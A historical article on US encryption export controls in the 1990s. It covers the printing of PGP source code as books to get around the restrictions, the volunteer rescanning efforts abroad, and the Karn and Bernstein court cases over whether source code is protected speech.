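# The PGP source code book: printing encryption software to get around export controls

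## Why the code could be printed but not sent abroad on a disk

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) is a program for encrypting email and files. Phil Zimmermann released it as free software in June 1991, when United States law classed strong encryption software as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a licence. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's complete source code in a hardcover book, *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, and sold it abroad without a licence. The State Department had already allowed another book of encryption code to be exported freely, but had refused to allow the export of the same code on a floppy disk. Popular accounts often confuse the 1995 book with a set of books that Zimmermann's company printed in 1997, which contained a later version, PGP 5.0.

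### The program and the munitions list

Older ciphers require both parties to hold the same secret key, which they must first exchange by a safe route. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman made public in 1976, removes that step. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to them, and a related private key that decrypts it. PGP brought this method to ordinary personal computers. *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) describes how the mid-1990s version compressed a message, encrypted it with a conventional cipher called IDEA, and used the public-key system RSA to manage keys and sign messages.

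Programmers write software as source code, in a language such as C. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, the binary instructions that the machine executes. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, the appeal court's opinion on mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the export rules, Fletcher (1999) stressed that programmers intend source code to be read by people, even if untrained readers can understand little of it. The dispute over exports arose because a page of C can teach a reader how a cipher works and can also be compiled into a working cipher.

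Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president may designate "defense articles", which nobody may export without a licence. The State Department listed them in the United States Munitions List, part of its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The list included tanks, body armour, radar and cryptographic software that could keep information secret. When an exporter applied for a licence, officials weighed who would use the item and for what, but Zimmermann wrote that licences were hard to get for encryption the government could not easily break. Anyone unsure whether the list covered an item could ask the State Department to rule by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. The Commerce Department separately controlled goods with both civilian and military uses under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

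The government controlled encryption exports to protect its ability to intercept foreign communications. According to *Brief for the Appellees* (Hunger, Holder and colleagues), the Justice Department's defence of the policy on appeal, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals and passes what it learns to military commanders and policymakers at short notice. Many of its targets encrypt their messages, and a stronger cipher makes it more likely that analysts cannot read a message at all, or can read it only with prohibitive effort. A State Department official quoted by Fletcher had in mind foreign forces on the battlefield and aboard submarines, as well as terrorists and drug smugglers. Even imperfect controls could serve this purpose. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that sides firmly with the policy's opponents, describes the aim as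 delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad. It also describes how American companies sold weakened products overseas or stayed out of foreign markets as a result.

Zimmermann considered the same property, that no third party can read a message, from the sender's point of view. In his *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written in support of Bernstein's lawsuit, he argued that computers had reduced the labour surveillance takes. Paper letters have to be steamed open one at a time, while software can scan everybody's email for keywords. He compared the first to fishing with a hook and line and the second to driftnet fishing. He hurried PGP out in 1991 because a non-binding resolution in a Senate bill called on makers of communications equipment to give the government access to encrypted messages, and he wanted the public to have strong encryption before Congress could outlaw it. The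 resolution failed. He also cited human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, that used PGP to protect people overseas.

Encryption that protects a witness in Guatemala also protects a smuggler, and nobody had a design that would protect only the witness. The Clinton administration's answer was the Clipper chip, a telephone device that would have encrypted calls with a key the government also held. Zimmermann thought this confirmed his fears, and he saw the export controls as a way to discourage any encryption the government could not decrypt.

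### How PGP left the country

Zimmermann's defence lawyer, Philip Dubois, told journalists in his correspondence that Zimmermann had meant PGP for American citizens and that measures to keep it inside the country had failed. The Independent reported that a friend of Zimmermann's, not Zimmermann himself, copied the program to the Internet. It quickly spread around the world, and by 1995 both Zimmermann and Dubois were calling it the standard for encrypted email. MIT later distributed PGP from its own site and also tried to confine it to the United States, but Dubois said this failed too.

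The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. A conviction could have brought up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to a million dollars. In November 1994, customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, outside Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour, and questioned him without a lawyer, though he repeatedly asked for one. The case against him was legally uncertain because no court had decided whether posting a program on the Internet inside the United States counted as exporting it. Dubois expected the government to use an indictment to establish that it did.

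On 11 January 1996 William Keane, an assistant US attorney in San Jose, sent Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, a letter closing the investigation. Dubois (1996) published it the next day in *News Release*. Keane's office also announced that it would prosecute nobody over the June 1991 posting of PGP to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and that it would not give its reasons. Dubois could only speculate that Zimmermann might have broken no law, or that prosecutors might have feared a judge would rule that posting was not exporting or would strike down the export law. *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996) relays Keane's warning to the *Wall Street Journal* "against concluding the Internet is now free for export". His decision concerned the 1991 posting and left open the status of the MIT Press book, which had by then been on sale for seven months.

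### Schneier's book and Karn's disk

The idea of printing PGP's source code as a book came from a State Department ruling on Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a widely available textbook. Part Five of the textbook prints source code for several strong ciphers. On 12 February 1994 Phil Karn, a network engineer acting on his own behalf, asked the department whether the export rules covered the book. The department replied on 2 March that the book was in the public domain and outside its control, but warned that the ruling did not extend to disks Schneier offered with the code on them. Karn then submitted a disk holding only the code from Part Five. Officials ruled that it was a defence article, and upheld that ruling on 7 October 1994 and, finally, on 13 June 1995.

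The ITAR exempted technical data "in the public domain", meaning published material that anyone could find in a bookshop or a library. Technical data was roughly know-how about defence articles, but the munitions list named cryptographic software as a defence article in its own right. The State Department (1994) therefore told Karn that such software was not technical data. It reasoned that publishing the software could not free it from control. In the final refusal letter (State Department, 1995), Assistant Secretary Thomas McNamara wrote that the department controlled such software "because it can function to encrypt communications" and not for any information in it.

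McNamara's argument supports restricting the disk, but it is weaker as a reason for treating the book differently, because a foreigner could type or scan the printed listings into a computer and compile the result. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, summed up the official position as a belief that foreigners cannot type. He sued on 21 September 1995, claiming that the department had acted arbitrarily and had violated his rights to free speech and due process.

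The government's best reply came from Karn's own evidence. To show how easy the conversion was, he had scanned some of Schneier's listings with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. The software misread the digit 0 as the letter O, or the reverse, and also mixed up the vertical bar and the letter I. Karn corrected the errors he saw, and the compiler then found others he had missed. The printed listing also contained mistakes, and the program gave wrong results even after it compiled. Karn fixed one more misprint, then needed another hour to find the last fault. Hunger and colleagues pointed out that Karn was an expert who had helped to edit the book. Few people abroad had his skill, so code on a disk was more likely than code on paper to give them strong encryption.

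The government did not deny that scanning worked, but argued that it took effort and introduced errors. It therefore accepted that it might have to reconsider its treatment of print as OCR improved.

Judge Charles Richey threw out the suit, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, on 22 March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the munitions list (Richey 1996). He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. He then applied the Supreme Court's test for rules not aimed at the content of speech, which upholds a rule if the government has the power to make it, it furthers an important interest, and it restricts expression no more than that interest requires. Richey found that the controls on the disk passed. Karn objected that the same code was already on the Internet abroad, but Richey would not review a foreign policy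 judgment, and added that without the controls foreign targets would have more encryption products to choose from. Due process required only a rational ground for treating the book and disk differently, and he found one in Karn's concession that the book takes more time and effort to use. He expressly left open whether the government could also control the book.

No higher court settled the matter. The appeal judges heard argument on 10 January 1997 and sent the case back eleven days later, because the government had just moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's (Karn, 1999, *The Applied Cryptography Case: Detailed History*). The Commerce Department again refused to allow the disk's export that August. In January 2000, new regulations let publicly available encryption source code be exported freely in practice, and Karn let the court dismiss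 the case as moot.

### The MIT Press book

Zimmermann met Robert Prior, an editor at MIT Press, in mid-1994, a few months after the State Department had cleared Schneier's book. In his preface, dated November 1994, Zimmermann cited that ruling and argued that the government would find it politically difficult to forbid the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. He said he would therefore publish PGP in a book that OCR software could read, ask for the same ruling and see what happened. He claimed no great literary or teaching value for the contents, and admitted that the code was not a model of clean design and that little of what he had written himself remained in it.

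*PGP: Source Code and Internals* consists almost entirely of code, whereas its precedent, *Applied Cryptography*, explains ciphers and their history and puts the listings at the end. MIT Press told the State Department in its commodity jurisdiction request that the book contained everything needed for a full implementation of PGP, in a typeface that both people and scanners could read, and that anyone who scanned and compiled the code would have a working program. Brian LaMacchia of MIT said in October 1995 that the press had used a special OCR font as planned, correcting a rumor that it had dropped the idea.

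Accounts also differ on whether the book contains PGP 2.6.1 or 2.6.2. The most direct evidence favours 2.6.2. Zimmermann's preface describes that version, and he says the request to the State Department named it. The timing also fits, since *PGP User's Guide, Volume II* (Zimmermann, 1994), the manual for 2.6.2, has a revision date of 11 October 1994, before he finished the preface.

*Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, another document from Bernstein's lawsuit, is the main source for what happened to the request. On 24 January 1995 Prior sent the page proofs to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls and argued in a letter that the munitions list did not cover the book. A month later he learned that the request had a case number, that the Defense and Commerce Departments had copies, and that the review should take 20 to 30 days. He telephoned every week or two. On 26 April he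 wrote to Martha Harris, the official who had turned down Karn's first appeal, to ask for a quicker decision. The planned publication date in May passed without a decision.

On 6 June 1995 MIT Press published anyway, and shipped copies to its British warehouse, to bookshops across Europe and in Israel, Australia and Japan, and to individual customers in many countries. (Zimmermann's declaration dates publication to March, but Prior ran the schedule and his dates are more exact.) Also on 6 June, Prior's contact at the State Department told him that Commerce saw no reason for arms controls on a book generally available to the public. He added informally that the NSA had recommended controlling it under the ITAR, but he could not put this in writing.

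The request was still unanswered in October 1995, and Prior wrote in his later declaration that no answer ever came. The book sold out two printings and went out of print without any agency trying to stop it, so the government neither formally approved nor forbade its export. Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies could not agree, which fits what Prior was told and is a more likely explanation for the silence than tacit consent. Stopping the book would also have achieved little for the NSA, because PGP had been circulating abroad for four years and the book was much more a test of the export rule than a new source of encryption overseas.

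### Print under the Commerce Department

The government wrote its position on print into a regulation at the end of 1996. On 15 November President Clinton ordered the transfer of all encryption items, except those designed for military use, from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. The government's aims had not changed. Clinton stated that encryption products could harm national security if used abroad, and could threaten the safety of Americans and others if used by international criminal organisations. The new rules eased exports mainly for companies that promised to build products that let officials with legal authority recover the plain text.

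The bureau's rule explicitly exempted printed encryption source code from the EAR but covered the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM, even if it was publicly available. The EAR generally exempted other publicly available software. Clinton also ruled out the argument that similar software was already available abroad, on the ground that a court could not examine the facts without exposing classified information. In the letter refusing Karn's disk, the Bureau of Export Administration (1997) confirmed that printed encryption source code needed no licence.

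The administration exempted printed publications but was still reviewing whether to control "scannable encryption source or object code in printed form", and kept the option of doing so. Fletcher later remarked that this left some doubt about whether printed publications were really exempt. But Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP 2.0, welcomed the rule. Zimmermann had left Finney's name out of the 1994 preface because he lived within reach of American prosecutors. *Re: New crypto regulations* (Lesher, 1996), posted on the day the rule took effect, quotes a message in which Finney called the exemption "really quite welcome", since it had never been entirely clear that a book of source code was exportable. MIT Press had shipped its book relying on an unanswered letter, but Zimmermann's company had a published rule to rely on when it printed PGP 5.0 the following year.

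## How the printed pages became working software again

The people who scanned PGP had to make the text accurate enough to compile. They also had to be able to show that it had come from paper, because a perfect scan produces the same file that an exporter could have sent abroad illegally in seconds.

### The Bremen scan

Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, began working from the MIT Press book within months of its publication. In September 1995 he announced in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that his students had scanned the whole book, producing about 150 MB of images, and that OCR was under way. He gave the version as 2.6.1, and since he had the book in hand, this is some evidence against the 2.6.2 that Zimmermann's preface describes.

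Hortmann expected a partly automatic editing process to remove most of the errors and the compiler to catch the rest. He kept the images, the raw OCR output, his editing scripts and the intermediate files, and intended to mark every finished file with its origin, so that nobody could accuse him of simply downloading the code from America.

He was probably too optimistic about the compiler, which rejects text that breaks the rules of C but accepts a wrong number in a table. The last error Phil Karn found in Schneier's listing was a wrong number in a table. Judging by his court declaration, Karn spent about three and a half hours on 18 pages, including an hour learning to use the scanner. Finney (1997) passed the declaration on to other programmers as a warning in *OCR and Machine Readable Text*.

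Hortmann promised to put the code online once he was sure that German law allowed it. It is unclear whether he did. According to the *pgp-faq*, a guide for users, the international edition, PGP 2.6.3i, was instead based on MIT's source code, which somebody had exported illegally, and its developers restored faster encryption routines from an older version. The Bremen students showed that a foreign university could scan the book, but there is no good evidence that anyone used a program rebuilt from their work.

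### Twelve volumes leave California

Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published the source code of PGP 5.0 in mid-June 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* puts it at 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. *PGP 5.0 source available (but not online yet)* (Goldberg, 1997) lists five volumes of code common to all computers, three of Windows 95 code and four of Macintosh code. A bookshop in Mountain View, California, sold the complete set for $233.

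*The History of Code is Free Speech* (Hoffman, 2020) gives the fullest account of how the books left the country. Gene Hoffman, who was then the company's head of business development, says he and two lawyers chose OCR-B, a typeface designed for machines to read. The company sent the work to the Library of Congress and took copies to local bookshops. Its in-house lawyer, Bob Kohn, expected that a shop would eventually post a copy overseas and that the government would never indict a bookseller for it.

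But the company was in a hurry, so Hoffman secretly packed a set in a FedEx box. He handed it to Lucky Green at a meeting of the cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers who promoted encryption to protect privacy, and Green dropped it off at a FedEx office. Within days a Swedish website was displaying the shipping slip, and the Commerce Department's export control office called Kohn.

Kohn went to the office in San Jose with a copy of the book, a box of PGP software and a poster explaining public-key cryptography. He left unsure of the outcome, and told the developers to take their computers home every night in case the FBI raided the company. Two weeks later an official told him the department's lawyers agreed it was legal to sell a book.

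Hoffman wrote this more than twenty years later, and he has one important date wrong. He says encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department a few months after the inquiry, but the move came at the end of 1996, almost six months before the PGP 5.0 books appeared. The licence distributed with the scanned software, which the OpenBSD Handbook reproduces, cites the Commerce Department's exemption for printed code. Hoffman, who treats PGP 3.0 and 5.0 as the same product, may have been thinking partly of an earlier printing. The Computer History Museum's *Pretty Good Privacy 3.0 Pre-Alpha source code* (1996) is a catalogue entry for the last of three volumes, dated 8 December 1996 and 1,582 pages long. Still, an inquiry by the Commerce Department makes much more sense after the transfer than before it.

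Officials had some reason to ask questions despite the exemption, because they had kept the option of controlling scannable print and PGP Inc. had made its books as easy to scan as it knew how. If Hoffman's account is right, the department chose not to use that option, even though it seemed to apply to these books.

Other accounts describe different couriers. *The "cypherpunks" liberate PGP* (Eudes, 1997), a Le Monde article, says that activists carried the volumes to Europe in suitcases, but it wrongly credits a federal judge with the exemption for print. The Irish Times reported that activists bought the books and took them to Norway. More than one set may have gone to Europe. Ståle Schumacher, the Norwegian who ran the international PGP website and helped lead the scanning, insisted that Zimmermann and PGP Inc. "have no part in this". Hoffman's account of the shipping contradicts him,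 but Schumacher may have meant only the scanning, or may not have known who packed the box.

### Correcting the scans

Teams in Norway and the Netherlands scanned the pages and ran them through OCR software, which identifies unclear letters partly by what is likely in ordinary prose. But program code is full of strings that no dictionary contains. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a report by a pseudonymous proofreader, lists typical errors, such as "bn" becoming "ten" and "cfb" becoming "cib" or "cEb". Underscores sometimes became spaces, and lowercase letters at the start of names sometimes became capitals.

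To help proofreaders find such errors, PGP Inc. printed a checksum with each line, a short number calculated from the characters in that line. After a page is scanned, a program repeats the calculation and compares the result with the printed number.

Take the line `n=l;`, which sets n equal to a variable named l. Computers store each character as a number: 110 for n, 61 for the equals sign, 108 for l and 59 for the semicolon. A very simple checksum could add these up, to get 338, and keep the remainder after division by 256, which is 82. Suppose the OCR software misreads the letter l as the digit 1, whose number is 49. The line is now `n=1;`, the total is 279 and the remainder is 23. Because 23 does not match the printed 82, the program flags the line, and a proofreader looks at the paper and restores the l. The compiler would have accepted either version. (A practical checksum also takes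 account of the order of the characters, since a plain sum misses two that have changed places.)

The checksum scheme in the PGP 5.0 books had a serious flaw. The checksums counted spaces and tabs, but while a special symbol marked each tab, nothing showed how many spaces were next to it. A proofreader could know that a line was wrong, find every visible character correct, and have to try different combinations of blanks. Grant (1997) reports in *More PGP volunteers needed* that he spent about twelve hours on his hundred pages, mostly on spaces and tabs.

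In June 1997, Green asked in *New PGP signatures* for volunteers who were not American and had the software to run the checking programs. They did not need a scanner. Within weeks, Schumacher told Grant that he had more than seventy volunteers, and Antonomasia and Eudes both put the final number at about eighty. Each volunteer received a hundred pages. If Grant's pace was typical, correcting 6,000 pages would have taken around 720 hours.

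Some of the proofreading was avoidable. Antonomasia estimated that perhaps 30 per cent of it was spent on comments, the notes to human readers that a compiler ignores. The OCR software also misread checksums, so a correct line could look faulty. In one case it produced a checksum in a valid format but with two wrong digits. For part of the final weekend the proofreaders worked without the printed originals, because somebody had mislaid them.

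Proofreaders and onlookers soon proposed shortcuts. In *Comments on PGP5.0 OCR* (1997), a mailing-list exchange, the programmer Adam Back suggested filling a book with two-dimensional barcodes, which would take less paper. Barcodes would also have been easier to scan, but a book that people couldn't read would have been harder to defend as a book. Another participant proposed sending the scanned text back to the United States, comparing it with the original, and exporting only a list of corrections, though he wondered whether he had missed some legal catch.

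### What the scan added

The last proofreaders finished at four in the morning on Monday 11 August 1997, in a tent at Hacking in Progress, an open-air computer security gathering near Almere in the Netherlands. Eudes describes cheering, music and bonfires when the news spread that PGP 5.0 was on a server in Norway. Anyone could now download the files from the University of Oslo's website and compile them. The trade magazine PC Week called them "a perfect copy" of the source code in a report that Farber (1997), in *IP*, circulated to his mailing list.

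People outside the United States could already get the program, though. While the scanning was still under way, The Irish Times reported that the version MIT distributed to Americans had appeared on a server in the Netherlands, presumably through an illegal export. Foreign users also already had earlier versions of PGP. Muffett claims in *The PGPi scanning project* that global access to strong cryptography "would not be where it is today" without the 1997 books, but that gives the books too much credit, at least as a way of getting PGP to foreign users.

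The scan let people abroad use and distribute PGP 5.0 without relying on an illegal export. It also gave programmers code they could modify, since MIT's download was a finished program. Grant had complained in June that he could not modify PGP 5.0 until people finished scanning its source code. According to the licence, the source was also published so that independent cryptographers could check that the program had no hidden back doors. The OpenBSD Handbook still lists the scanned release as a package for OpenBSD, a free operating system.

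### PGP 5.5 and the binary file

Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, a project manager at Tilburg University's computer centre, scanned and corrected the next version, PGP 5.5, by themselves between Christmas 1997 and 5 January 1998. One of the many volunteers who had proofread an earlier version found this suspiciously quick and asked how they had done it. Camphausen (1998) published Nijssen's reply in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*.

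Nijssen put the total at roughly 100 hours. An automatic feeder held 50 sheets, and the scanner and OCR software took just under 30 seconds per page. They scanned about 10,000 pages, although the books had only about 7,500, because they threw away an early batch of about 3,000 with poor OCR results. At that speed, scanning alone would have taken about 80 hours, but the machine needed attention only when the feeder ran out.

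The larger improvement was in the books. The new format printed a tiny black triangle for each consecutive space after the first. Tabs had their own symbol, and underscores had small curls so that the software would not miss them. A new repair program corrected many common OCR errors. A hundred pages now took between half an hour and four hours, compared with twelve hours for Grant. Nijssen guessed that this time the company had tested the scanning before printing the books.

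The hardest part of PGP 5.0 to reconstruct was BINARIES.ZIP, a compressed archive that the company had printed as many pages of characters. A misspelt command in source code looks wrong to a proofreader, but compressed data has no words or grammar to help them spot a wrong character, and a single mistake can ruin the archive.

For version 5.5, Nijssen stopped trying to correct these pages by eye. He deleted every page with an error, used a program to list the missing pages, and scanned those again. A second scan often worked, and the checksums showed when it had. The number of remaining pages fell from 217 to 30 and then to 6. He had to correct the last 6 by hand because some lines near the margin had too little ink. The whole file took him less than eight hours.

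Camphausen had also asked whether the pair had received special help. Nijssen said they had not and would have refused it, because they thought the game should be played "by the book". Like Hortmann, he was protecting the claim that the code had come from paper.

### *Cracking DES*

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group backing Bernstein's lawsuit, borrowed the method in 1998. It had built a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used cipher, by trying one key after another, and it wanted other researchers to be able to check the design. Putting the software on the Web would have broken the export rules, so EFF printed it in *Cracking DES*, with the instruction "Scan This Book!" on the title page.

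A reader with only the book faced a circular problem, because the program that checked scanned pages was itself on paper. *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of the book, explains PGP Inc.'s solution. The reader first scans a single page containing a short program in Perl, a common scripting language, and corrects it by hand. He then makes a second copy, deletes its checksums so that it will run, and uses it to check the first copy. If the program finds a bad line, it opens a text editor there and starts again once the reader has fixed the line. When every line passes, the program writes out a clean copy of itself.

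The reader next uses that program to check a second page, which contains a stronger version. The stronger version also tests a checksum for the whole page, which helps it catch errors that the line checksums miss, and it can process the rest of the book. Neither program corrects much automatically. Readers needed separate tools for that, which PGP Inc. had published in another book.

*README file for Cracking_DES.zip* (teun, 1998) describes how one reader followed the instruction on the title page. He was almost certainly Nijssen, who also signed his messages "teun". The book reached him on 26 July, nine days after EFF announced its machine, and he used the PGP tools to turn the printed code into an electronic archive. He complained that EFF had shrunk the pages, which meant he had to restore many spaces and semicolons by hand, and he advised future publishers to test their pages on a scanner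 first. By 31 July another website had part of the book online. EFF planned to link to any electronic copy that appeared overseas, because the Commerce Department had stated that a link to foreign encryption software was not an export.

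## Bernstein v. United States and whether code is speech

The publishers of PGP and *Cracking DES* used the export rule's exemption for paper. Daniel Bernstein instead asked the courts to strike the rule down. He argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech let him publish a program he had written without first getting the government's permission.

### Snuffle

Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, partly to make a point about the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output that cannot practically be reversed. Programmers use hash functions to check files for errors and to sign messages. According to Fletcher, Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because anyone could build a cipher from a hash function that was already public.

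Snuffle showed how to encrypt messages using a hash function and a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. Every 32 characters, the program combines the key with the characters it has most recently encrypted and puts the result through the hash function. It uses the output to disguise the next part of the message, and the receiver's program computes the same output to remove the disguise. The source code, written in C, filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one.

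Bernstein had described Snuffle in a mathematical paper and in C code, and he later wrote English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. According to EFF's list of case papers, he first asked the State Department for a ruling on 30 June 1992, and it replied on 20 August. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export it in any of the three forms. In July 1993 he split the material into five requests, and the department answered them all with a single ruling.

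Bernstein sued on 21 February 1995. That June the State Department announced that it had never meant to restrict the paper, only the code and the instructions. The instructions were a page of English prose, so the department was still claiming control over prose more than a year after it had cleared Schneier's book with its printed listings.

### Three rulings by Judge Patel

On 15 April 1996, Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, refused the government's request to dismiss the case. Three weeks earlier, Judge Richey had only assumed that the First Amendment protected Karn's source code, but Patel decided the question. *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003) quotes the passage in which she compared programming languages to German and French and concluded that "source code is speech".

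Bernstein's lawyers had also given her embarrassing memos from the government's files. In one, Theodore Olson of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel warned that the ITAR reached too far into protected speech. Another, written for the State Department's legal adviser, recommended that the department narrow the rules itself before a court did.

Patel's *Memorandum and Order* of 9 December 1996 held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, though she rejected most of Bernstein's complaints that the rules were vague or too broad. By then President Clinton had ordered that this licensing move to the Commerce Department. In a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government denied that the move was a response to her ruling, and the dates support this, since Clinton had announced it three weeks earlier. But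 the government conceded that the licensing policy stayed largely the same. Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge the new rules.

On 25 August 1997 Patel struck those down too and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle. Two weeks later she narrowed the order to Snuffle and its updates while the government appealed. On 22 September the appeal court suspended the narrowed order as well, so Bernstein still could not put his code on the Internet despite having won three times.

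### The appeal court's reasoning

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Fletcher's opinion concentrated on prior restraint, which means requiring people to get permission before they speak. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules because cautious speakers censor themselves and officials can hide their reasons for refusing permission. A person may challenge an entire licensing system without first applying for a licence if the system gives officials wide power to favour some speakers over others and is connected closely enough to expression to create a real danger of censorship.

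Commerce Department officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. The government promised that officials would not discriminate based on content, but Fletcher replied that a speaker should not have to depend on a censor's good faith.

The harder question was whether source code counts as expression. She reasoned that cryptographers write it to set out a method precisely enough for colleagues to criticise, and that colleagues can compile it to test the method. She compared this to a mathematician's use of equations. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, had supplied an example. The definition of a square root doesn't show how to find one, but an ancient procedure does: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat.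 For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5 and then to about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. Abelson wrote the procedure as a few lines of the language Lisp, which a programmer can read as an explanation and a computer can run.

The government hardly disputed that cryptographers use code this way. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can direct a computer without telling the user anything, and that the rules were aimed only at this function. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until somebody compiles it, which is true but a weak point, since compiling takes a few keystrokes. She also held that a little "direct functionality" could not cancel the protection that expression otherwise has. On the government's logic, she wrote in a footnote, the Supreme Court should have begun its case about a burned draft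 card by asking whether the flames had kept the protester warm. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not give the government the power to license speech.

It also didn't matter to her that the rules covered only exports. The right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, and the Commerce Department treated posting code on the Internet as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. The rules therefore restricted what he could publish to Americans as well.

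A licensing system for speech can still be lawful if it has strict safeguards. The Supreme Court set out three in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Fletcher found that the encryption rules failed on the first two, and so did not need to consider the third. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time". The rules allowed no appeal to a court after that.

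Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle contained none and nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers use it to express ideas. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She also noted that courts may allow a prior restraint when the government proves that publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, which the government had not claimed about Snuffle. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review might therefore have survived. The court's order was broader than its reasoning. The government asked the judges to limit it to source code, but they said they could not rewrite the regulations line by line and left Patel's order standing.

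Myron Bright, who cast the second vote, agreed that source code is communication between programmers. But he also saw merit in the dissent's view of what code does, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

### Nelson's dissent

Judge T. G. Nelson accepted that Bernstein himself used code to express ideas, but thought his case was not typical of what the export rules mostly governed. Programmers write source code because writing object code by hand, in ones and zeros, would be far too slow. Nelson saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought most people who obtain encryption code from abroad want to keep their messages secret, and have neither the wish to discuss the code nor the ability to understand it. He therefore considered exporting code closer to supplying equipment than to expressing ideas.

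That mattered because the courts allow a challenge to a whole system only when the law is aimed at expression, or at conduct that people commonly use to express themselves. Nelson cited an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Roulette v. City of Seattle*, which held that it was not enough that people sometimes sit to express something. The encryption rules covered hardware as well as software, but they exempted printed articles containing source code. Nelson took this exemption as evidence that the government objected to what code could do on a computer, not to the ideas in it. He would have lifted the order protecting Bernstein and sent the case back for Patel to decide whether the rules were unlawful as applied to Bernstein.

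The argument from print is good, because a government that wanted to suppress cryptographic ideas would probably not have allowed the export of Schneier's textbook. Fletcher answered that a licensing system can censor people whatever its purpose, and that Bernstein's experts had shown that cryptographers often use source code to communicate, while the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. She quoted a State Department official's statement that the NSA wanted software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does". She read this as proof that the government would restrict code however expressive it was, though Nelson could as easily have cited it to support his own position.

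On the evidence before the court, Fletcher had the stronger argument about academic cryptographers, while Nelson was probably right about most users of encryption software. Their underlying disagreement is over whether the minority who use code to express ideas should be able to have a rule struck down for everyone, or only win an exception for themselves.

### How the case ended

The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel of eleven judges and withdrew the May opinion, so that opinion is not binding. EFF's short summary of the case presents the May ruling as the result and does not mention the withdrawal. This may help explain why people still cite *Bernstein* as settled law.

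The eleven judges never heard the case. On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules, with a large exception for publicly available encryption source code, though exporters still had to notify the government. A clarification from June 2002 states that anyone could export such code, and the object code made from it, after notifying the department or sending it a copy. A reader quoted the clarification in a comment on Brockmeier's article to correct the claim that almost any export of encryption software still needed a licence. For most programmers, giving notice was very different from getting a licence because they no longer had to wait for an official to agree.

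In March 2000 Bernstein asked the Ninth Circuit to return the case to Patel so that she could examine the new rules, and the court did so on 11 April. He filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing that October the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, backed away from several of them. He assured Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed part of an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers needed no licence.

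Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional, although some accounts wrongly say that the parties settled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, which reproduces the court's docket, lists the government as the winner and records no relief for Bernstein. It dates her ruling to 8 July, while Brockmeier gives 28 July and a second dismissal in October. The Clearinghouse gives the ground as lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein had not shown the rules threatened him personally. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, gives it as ripeness, meaning that the dispute had not yet become concrete, which amounts to much the same thing here. Patel relied on Coppolino's "repeated assurances", as quoted in Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), and wrote that Bernstein could return to court if the government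 made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him.

Bernstein won four rulings against the old regulations, and by the end he was free to publish. But he left no appellate precedent, because each time he got close to one, the government changed the rules. The lawsuit's influence on those changes is unclear, since the encryption industry was also pressing for them and the government always denied that it was reacting to the court.

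### *Junger* and *Corley*

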